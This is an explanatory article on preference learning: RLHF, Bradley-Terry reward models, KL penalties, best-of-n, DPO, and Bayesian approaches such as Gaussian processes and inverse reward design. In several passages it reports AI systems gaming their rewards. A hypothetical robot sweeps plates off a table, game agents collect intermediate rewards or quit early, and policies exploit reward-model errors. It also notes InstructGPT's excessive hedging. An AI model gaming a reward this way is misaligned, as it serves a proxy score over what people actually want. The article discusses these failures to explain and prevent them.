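# Preference learning and Bayesian methods for aligning AI systems with human judgements

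## What does it mean to learn what people value from their choices?

Preference learning is a family of methods for working out what people value from the choices they make. In the most common form today, a person reads two answers from an AI system and picks the better one. A program uses many such picks to learn a rule for scoring answers numerically, and developers then train the system to produce answers that score highly. Bayesian methods keep many candidate scoring rules instead of one, each with a probability, so that the system can represent what it has not yet learned about the people it serves.

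The best-known method of learning what people value from their choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as an important tool for deploying new AI systems. Stanford's graduate course *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) presents the wider subject of preference learning as central to modern language modelling, with foundations in fields as different as psychological measurement and the economics of choice.

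### Why not write the objective down?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses cleaning a table as an example of a task with no obvious scoring rule, because the rule has to refer to what the robot's sensors detect. For a robot that clears the table after dinner, a designer might settle for one point for every second its camera shows a bare surface. The robot could then get the maximum score by sweeping the plates onto the floor or pointing its camera at the wall.

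The designer can patch the rule by taking off points for broken plates, and then for plates put away dirty. But each patch requires another guess at how much one thing is worth against another, which is the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes this point about driving, which millions of people do every day without being able to say exactly how they weigh its different aims against each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real examples of game-playing programs that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

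People who cannot write a rule for what makes a table well cleared can usually say which of two tables looks better. Preference learning relies on this ability to recognise good results. Lambert calls the resulting data a proxy because they stand in for an objective that nobody can state precisely.

### The basic terms

Suppose an assistant program can answer questions briefly or at length, and its designers want to learn which a particular user values more. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or answer a number, with higher numbers meaning better. For this user, it might give brief answers a 2 and long ones a 1. A *policy* is the AI system seen as a rule for choosing actions or producing answers, such as "be brief unless the user asks for detail". A *comparison* is a record that a person preferred one of two options, such as the user choosing the brief answer after seeing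 both. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from comparisons to estimate the reward function. It can then score answers no person has judged, giving perhaps 0.7 to a new brief answer and −0.3 to a new long one. RLHF trains a policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A *choice model* is an assumption about how a user's values produce the user's picks. In a very simple choice model, people pick the answer they value more four times out of five and mistakenly pick the other one time in five.

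A choice model lets the designers reason about probabilities. Before they ask anything, they may think the user is equally likely to prefer brief answers or long ones. This 50–50 split is their *prior*, the probabilities they give to the hypotheses before seeing data. The user then picks a brief answer. A user who prefers brief answers is four times as likely to do that as one who prefers long ones, so the split moves to 80–20. This is the *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing the data. A second brief pick moves it to about 94–6.

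The remaining 6 per cent is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with a few more comparisons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the choices themselves, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it. Even when the designers are almost certain that the user likes brevity, they should expect the user to pick the longer answer one time in five.

Real people may be less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They made the same choice in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer "much" better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with the randomness mattering most when two options are close.

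Christiano and colleagues accounted for both kinds of uncertainty. They trained three reward models on different random resamplings of the same comparisons and treated disagreement among them as a sign of missing data. They also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the better option is.

### Why ask for comparisons instead of marks?

Marks out of five often disappoint, even though they look like the richer kind of data. The statistician Ralph Bradley (1953) explained why in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*. Members of a tasting panel may use the same scale differently. Some spread their scores over the whole range, some keep to one part of it, and some mark higher than others. A sample's score also depends on the other samples tasted with it. Bradley quotes two food researchers who called a scale without fixed reference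 samples a "rubber yardstick", since a wide gap between two samples would shrink once a third, better one was added.

People use the same rating scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, the raters' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the lowest or highest mark 10 per cent of the time, and another did so 81 per cent of the time. The difference between one rater's 3 and another's 4 may therefore reflect the raters more than the items. When the experts compared pairs instead, their individual rankings were modestly closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for marks. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which had only eight participants, also found that people agreed with each other more when making comparisons,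 and that they worked faster.

Marks can be coarse as well as inconsistent. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) describes two answers that both deserve a 3 for helpfulness, although a reader would still prefer one of them. It also reports that converting such marks into comparisons, by subtracting one from the other, produced disappointing reward models.

The standard objection to comparisons, which Bradley acknowledged, is that they don't record the size of the difference. "A is better than B" could mean that A is slightly better or vastly better. In practice this may matter little. Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores using a simulated judge that could report exact scores, which removed human inconsistency. On simulated robotics tasks, learning from the judge's comparisons still worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the scores varied so widely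 in scale. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better. Given enough comparisons, a method nearly a century old can also recover the size of the difference.

### From crimes and roast pork to backflips

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who judges the same pair repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each item makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical strength, and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at the time. The closer two items are on the scale, the more often their order changes, so the share of votes measures the distance between them. If 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social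 Values*, Thurstone tried this on 266 students, who compared 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs. The resulting scale implied that 83 per cent of them would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. Bradley recalls in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that their interest came from taste testing, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had apparently proposed the same model for chess players in 1929. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive worth and sets its chance of winning a comparison equal to its share of the pair's combined worth. In applications the two models give very similar results, and most reward models use Bradley and Terry's.

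Engineers and AI researchers started from behaviour instead of votes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the task of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour maximises that reward. They wanted to recover the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). They also identified the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives everything zero fits any behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations also requires someone who can perform the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. In 2011 two research groups independently proposed learning from people's preferences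 between behaviours. Christiano and colleagues then combined comparisons with deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns by trial and error to increase its reward. People watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy on the model's scores, and they collected new comparisons as the behaviour changed. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring rule. Developers later applied the same method to written answers.

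### What does a choice reveal?

Thurstone specified that the scale of offences measured seriousness "as judged", and the students' judgements might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The close match between 83 and 82 per cent shows that one scale can account for the votes, but it is not evidence that the students judged the offences correctly. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" and claimed only that it allows checks of internal consistency.

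The same caution applies when a person chooses between two answers from a chatbot. Suppose a student asks for help with an algebra problem. One answer is fluent but contains a mistake, and the other is correct but dull. The student picks the fluent one, though they would have picked the dull one if they had noticed the mistake, so their actual choice differs from their informed preference. What is good for the student may differ from both. A hint without a solution might teach the most, but a student with homework due in an hour could know this and still not want it.

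A comparison records which option a person picked. To infer the person's informed preference from that pick, designers must assume something about what the person did not know. To infer the person's welfare, they need a view about what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about whether a fully informed preference can be mistaken about that. Lambert, citing the economist Amartya Sen, makes a related distinction between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). Lambert adds that preferences change with experience and that the way a screen displays the options can sway people.

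How much this matters depends on the question. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The reader has no facts to check, so their choice is probably about the best evidence available. With medical advice, a reader who cannot check the facts may choose the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to their health.

We can therefore ask two questions about any score learned from choices. The first is whether the score is correct, which depends partly on whether the designers wanted it to measure what people pick, what they would prefer if they were informed, or their welfare. The second is whether the system's stated uncertainty is large where its errors are large.

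An example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work shows how a score can hide disagreement between people. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs fed three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. In the pooled results, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like a near tie with some noise. But the first taster chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. A single score fitted to the pooled votes describes neither taster, and it looks much like a score from two people who could not taste any difference.

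## How do comparisons become a score, and the score a behaviour?

AI researchers who use the Bradley-Terry model work with the logarithm of each item's worth, which they call the reward and write as r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a reward gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

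Suppose people compare A with B 40 times and choose A 30 times. The odds are 30 to 10, or 3, and the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 1.1. If people also choose B over C in 24 of 40 comparisons, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is about 0.4. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model can still predict the result. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, about 1.5. Adding logarithms means multiplying odds, so the odds of A over C are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82 per cent.

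We can record all of this by giving C a reward of 0, B 0.4 and A 1.5. The zero is arbitrary, because rewards of 100, 100.4 and 101.5 have the same gaps and lead to the same predictions. Since people only compare answers to the same question, the constant added to the rewards can differ from one question to the next. If a reward model gives a pancake recipe 3 and some tax advice 1, it doesn't follow that the recipe is the better answer.

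Doubling every reward would raise the predicted odds of A over B from 3 to 9, which would no longer match the votes. So the comparisons fix the scale of the rewards, and the gap between two rewards measures how consistently people choose one option over the other. Nearly everyone would take eleven pounds over ten, so the model puts a wide gap between them, even though they differ by only a pound. If A had won all 40 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between A and B would be infinite.

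### Fitting a reward model

Counting votes works for three answers, but a chatbot's answers are nearly all new, so developers need a reward model. They usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

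The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the network assigned to the choice the person made. If the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, that probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the probability is 12 per cent and the loss is 2.13. Each training step raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's in proportion to the probability the network assigned to the choice the person did not make, so the choices it gave the lowest probability have the most influence.

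For A and B, this gives the same answer as counting wins. Let p be the predicted probability that A wins. Each of A's 30 wins widens the gap in proportion to 1 − p, and each of its 10 losses narrows it in proportion to p. These effects balance when 30(1 − p) = 10p, so p is 0.75.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula puts every answer to a question on one scale, so it cannot represent cycles. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 30 votes to 10. The model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair. Cycles like this can arise when one answer is more accurate, another is clearer and a third is shorter. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes "general preference" methods that avoid the problem by learning to predict the winner of each pair directly, without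 giving each answer its own reward. The methods then search for a policy at a Nash equilibrium, which is roughly one that no other policy would beat in more than half of their comparisons.

The formula also makes the chance of a mistaken choice depend only on the gap between the two scores, regardless of the subject or how expert or hurried the rater is. As the gap grows, that chance falls to zero. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they allowed for 10 per cent of answers being random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95 per cent. When many people supply the comparisons, the single scale must also average over their disagreements.

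### Learning to play from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to video clips by adding up the rewards of every moment in each clip. If a rater called two clips equally good, they counted half a vote for each. If a rater could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested this approach on tasks that already had a score, but hid the score from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. Policies trained on human comparisons learned a good deal in most of the games, but the one for Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human comparisons worked better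 than the true score did with the same kind of learning algorithm. An untrained policy rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the true score gives it little to learn from, whereas the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

Christiano and colleagues did not report how often their raters agreed, but they did compare the raters with a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons were 50 to 100 per cent as effective as simulated ones, except on one task where they did better. On the Atari games, human comparisons often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated ones. They suggested that rater error and inconsistency between raters might explain part of the difference.

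When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had captured part of the true score, and the policy maximised that part. Clips of early, clumsy play contain little information about the situations that a better player reaches. The team concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons as the policy changes.

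### Staying close to the starting model

The same problem is worse for language models, because a policy can produce any string of words and the reward model has learned from a tiny sample of them. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model they started with. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to a question, and π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives it. The policy's objective is to maximise the average, over questions and over its own answers, of:

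r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets how much it reduces the reward. Suppose training makes each word of a 200-word answer 10 per cent more likely. The logarithm comes to about 19, so with β at 0.02 the answer loses 0.38 points of reward. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers, makes the ones that score better than expected more likely, and limits the size of each change.

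In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to discourage the policy from giving one kind of answer every time and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model learned from. Without the penalty, the policy is freer to exploit the reward model's errors, a failure known as over-optimisation.

For "Learning to summarize from human feedback", researchers collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. People preferred summaries from a model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which accounts for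 some of their advantage. After a correction for length, the preference rate for the largest trained model was still about 65 per cent.

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one question, the best possible policy, q, is:

q(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why q is the best policy, we can rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log[q(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z and substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and q. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and q are identical, so the best choice of π is q.

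Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often. With β at 1, the best policy gives them in the proportions 4.5 to 1.5 to 1, so it gives A three times as often as B, the same ratio in which people chose between them. With β at 0.5, the odds of A over B rise to 9 to 1. A policy trained with a low β will almost never give B, even though B won a quarter of the votes against A.

### Picking the best of several answers

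Best-of-n uses the score without training the policy. The developers draw n answers from the starting model, score them with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the starting model's answers, this method makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With n at 4, the top-scoring answers become four times as likely and a median answer becomes half as likely.

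Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model, which limits how far it can move from that model. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.9 for n = 128. The drawback is that the system must write n answers to every question.

The table compares the methods on the same three answers.

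| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 33% | 64% | 86% | 80% |
| B | 0.4 | 33% | 21% | 10% | 19% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 14% | 4% | 1% |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If A's lead over B shrank to almost nothing, the last column would stay the same, while the two columns for the penalised policy would show A and B nearly level. Best-of-n is therefore unaffected by errors in the size of a gap, but a trivial advantage counts as much as a large one.

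### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million, less any ties. Finally, the researchers trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, setting β to 0.02.

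In 85 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They still did so 71 per cent of the time when researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples of good answers. Raters even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The PPO stage for the largest model used less than 2 per cent of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training.

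InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it got worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tasks. A larger KL penalty did not fully restore reading comprehension and greatly reduced the reward. Mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the PPO stage worked better.

The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had been trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and the choices of other raters with 69.6 per cent accuracy.

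The raters' own disagreement limits how high that accuracy could go. If every pair were equally difficult, two raters who agreed 72.6 per cent of the time would each side with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, so a perfect reward model would be right 84 per cent of the time. If raters were instead unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 73 per cent of the time, but no reward model could be right more often than that. So the reward models may have been almost as accurate as possible, or 11 points short. Telling these cases apart would take several judgements of each pair, and most pairs in the InstructGPT data had only one, for reasons of cost.

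InstructGPT's tendency to hedge too much illustrates how a score turns into behaviour. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged. The reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly, and the policy would have learned to hedge.

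### Training without a reward model

RLHF is complicated to run. It needs several large networks at once, and the reinforcement learning can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

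r(y) = β log[q(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is difficult to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels, just as the arbitrary zero did. Putting the policy π in the place of q gives a loss that developers can calculate directly:

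loss = −log σ(β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)])

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made an answer. Each training step makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

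β does the same work here as in the KL penalty. To match the 30 votes to 10 for A over B, DPO has to multiply the policy's odds of A over B by 3 if β is 1, by 9 if β is 0.5, and by about 59,000 if β is 0.1.

Since the loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's, it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared.

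Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as picking the best of 128 answers, with far less computation.

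The human judgements are also a small check on the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that people's choices are noisier when the options are closer in quality. People agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time when comparing DPO with PPO at its best setting, a fairly close contest, and 87 per cent of the time when comparing that PPO setting with a much worse one, which lost 83 per cent of the time.

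The basic form of DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, as in the Pong experiment where all the comparisons were collected at the start. Developers can collect new comparisons from the updated policy and train again, but this makes the method somewhat less simple. Rafailov and colleagues did not settle how over-optimisation appears in DPO, and asked whether a slight decline late in one of their training runs was an example.

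### What human comparisons are for now

Human comparisons were the main source of reward when Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, but in 2025 and 2026 they are one source among several. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs the code, so no human rater has to judge it. But as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, developers still have to decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about an answer's style or length.

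For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers. The judge may choose between two answers, as a human rater would, or mark one answer against a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), a program generated and refined rubrics for health questions, one language model used them to mark answers, and another trained on the marks. The researchers then evaluated the trained model on 500 further questions, using rubrics written by human experts. Rubrics make the reasons for a score visible, which a reward model does not, but the score still depends on how well the judge applies them.

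Developers still use human preferences as one part of training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose developers trained specialist versions for seven areas, including mathematics, code, tool use and human preference, and then used the specialists' answers to train a single general model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company pays workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the card, the later stages of training aim to produce behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document the company wrote. The workers' choices are therefore evidence about how to meet a standard that Anthropic has set.

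Some developers now do RLHF without collecting any comparisons of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe with an RLHF stage for qualities that no program can check, where all the rewards come from a publicly available reward model. The developers took prompts from an older set of human comparisons but didn't use the human choices during training. They also tried prompts from a more varied collection, which were hard to score reliably with the reward model. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. Using a public reward model saves the cost of new raters, but its scores may be poor on questions unlike those it was trained on.

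The Bradley-Terry model cannot determine how to weigh these sources against each other when they are combined. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), some training runs mixed mathematics problems, which an automatic checker marked, with chat prompts, which a reward model scored. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the scale of the checker's marks. Comparisons between chat answers don't show how much a pleasant conversation is worth relative to a correct calculation, so someone has to choose the relative weight by hand, just as the designer of the table-clearing robot has to decide how many points to take off for a broken plate.

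## How does Bayesian inference represent uncertainty about what people want?

A reward model of the usual kind outputs one number for each answer, whether it learned from thousands of similar comparisons or from none. Bayesian inference keeps many possible reward functions and uses Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each one as data arrive:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

R is a reward function and D is the set of observed choices. P(R) is the prior and P(R | D) is the posterior. The choice model gives the *likelihood*, P(D | R), which is the probability of those choices if R were the person's true reward function. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

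Suppose a person chooses between an accurate answer and a flattering one. Hypothesis 1 is that they value the accurate answer one unit more than the flattering one, and hypothesis 2 is that they value it one unit less. The two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. By the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the accurate answer 73 per cent of the time under hypothesis 1 and 27 per cent of the time under hypothesis 2. If they pick it once, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.73 for hypothesis 1 and 0.5 × 0.27 for hypothesis 2. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 73 per cent.

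Repeated updates are easier to calculate using odds. Each accurate pick multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each flattering pick divides them by the same amount. Three accurate picks bring the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. Two accurate picks and one flattering pick, in any order, leave the probability at 73 per cent.

We predict the next choice by averaging over the hypotheses, which gives 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27, or about 71 per cent. More data could raise this to at most 73 per cent, because the person's choices are partly random.

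Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses it starts with. If the person picks the accurate answer 55 times out of 100, accurate picks outnumber the others by ten, and the odds on hypothesis 1 are about 22,000 to 1. Yet a 55 per cent preference implies a gap of only 0.2 units, a fifth of what hypothesis 1 assumes. Hypothesis 1 is wrong but gets nearly all the probability because the only alternative fits the choices even worse. An obvious remedy is to allow gaps of any size.

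### Gaussian processes

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) lets each option have any value and assumes only that similar options tend to have similar values. Its prior is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that assign values to options, in which the values of any group of options follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called a kernel sets the correlation between two options' values, which weakens as the options become less alike.

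*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) illustrates this with Alice's preferences about the temperature of her home. With the tutorial's kernel, the correlation between the values of 18 and 19 degrees is 0.80, between 18 and 20 it is 0.41, and between 18 and 24 it is almost zero. Evidence that Alice likes 19 degrees therefore raises the estimate for 18 and hardly affects the estimate for 24. After 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 degrees, it was still unclear from the posterior whether she prefers 20 to 18. After 40, the posterior probability that she prefers 20 was close to 1, although she had never compared the two directly. This version of the model assumes that Alice never makes a mistake, so it would give too much weight to each answer from a real person.

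Chu and Ghahramani allow for mistakes as Thurstone did, by adding normally distributed noise to each value before the person compares them. With this noise, the posterior no longer has a simple formula. They use the *Laplace approximation*, which finds the most probable set of values and fits a normal distribution around it, wide in the directions where the data leave the values loosely determined. The probability that the person prefers option r to option s is then:

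P(r preferred to s) = Φ((μ(r) − μ(s)) / √(2σ² + v))

Φ turns a number into a probability, much as the sigmoid does, and μ is the estimated value of an option. The term 2σ² is the noise in the person's choices (aleatoric uncertainty), and v is the remaining uncertainty about the gap between the two values (epistemic uncertainty). If the estimated gap and the noise term are both 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the option with the higher estimated value is 84 per cent when v is zero, but only 69 per cent when v is 3. More comparisons shrink v and move the prediction away from 50–50.

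On three of five test datasets, this method made significantly fewer errors than a standard classifier, and it did about as well on the other two. Chu and Ghahramani generated the comparisons from known quantities, such as house prices, so the tests show that the method can recover a hidden scale, but not that people make choices the way it assumes.

The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options but barely grows with the number of comparisons. The method therefore suits a choice among sixteen temperatures much better than it suits a chatbot, where nearly every answer is a new option. Researchers still use it where the options are few or easy to describe. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies it to matching users with language models, where each option is a model rather than a single answer. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) keeps Chu and Ghahramani's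 Laplace approximation.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

People also reveal their values by how they act when they aren't choosing between two options. Ng and Russell had shown that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir concluded that the output should be a probability distribution over those functions. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a place where the next move leads by chance to one of two other places or back to the same one. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour.

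Their choice model is the *Boltzmann rule*. For a person in situation s with reward function R, the probability of taking action a is:

P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ(s,a)) / (sum of e^(αQ(s,b)) over every available action b)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The number α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. If α is 0, the person chooses at random. With two actions, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in Q-values multiplied by α.

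The choice of α therefore determines how much an observer learns. In the accurate-or-flattering example, one pick from a person with an α of 3 is as informative as three picks from a person with an α of 1. An observer who overrates someone's reliability becomes too sure of what that person wants. People also make systematic errors, which the rule leaves out.

A few demonstrations are consistent with many reward functions, so the prior matters more here than with a large set of comparisons. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the observer knows nothing about the rewards, one concentrated near zero for tasks where most situations hardly matter, and one favouring extreme values for tasks with a few clear goals. They also prove that, given an expert's complete and flawless policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one of these priors, which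 makes it a special case of the Bayesian method that discards the rest of the distribution.

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm explores the posterior by taking a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it tries a small change to the current one. If the changed function is more probable given the data, the algorithm moves to it. If the changed function is a third as probable, the algorithm moves with a probability of one third. Over a long walk, the time spent at each reward function is proportional to its posterior probability. The walk uses only ratios of probabilities, so P(D), which is very hard to compute, cancels out. In tests with simulated experts on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, the average of the reward functions from the walk was closer to the true rewards than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

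Finding Q takes the most computation because, for each candidate reward function, the algorithm has to work out the best way to act, which amounts to solving the whole task. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by representing uncertainty about Q first. The reward for an action is then just its Q minus the discounted Q of the best action available afterwards. Their method can learn from watching an expert play Atari games, using only the raw pixels on the screen.

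They also checked calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. In 100 small grid worlds, their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier fast method. However, the simulated experts followed the Boltzmann rule, exactly as the choice model assumed. The test therefore shows that the approximation is good, but not how well calibrated the intervals would be for a person who chooses in some other way.

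### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests Rob on maps of dirt and grass. After deployment, Rob encounters lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into the lava.

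Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. The likelihood of a written reward is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the average *true* reward the robot would earn by following the written reward in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Two candidates for what Alice really wants agree about distance and grass, but only one penalises lava, by 10 points. No training map contains lava, so whatever reward Alice writes, Rob's training routes score the same under both candidates. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and the posterior equals the prior. If Rob began with a 10 per cent probability that Alice wants lava penalised, he keeps it, even though the reward she wrote has no penalty for lava. Her penalty for grass, however, is evidence of what she wants,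 because grass covers 30 per cent of the training map and a badly wrong penalty would have produced poor routes there.

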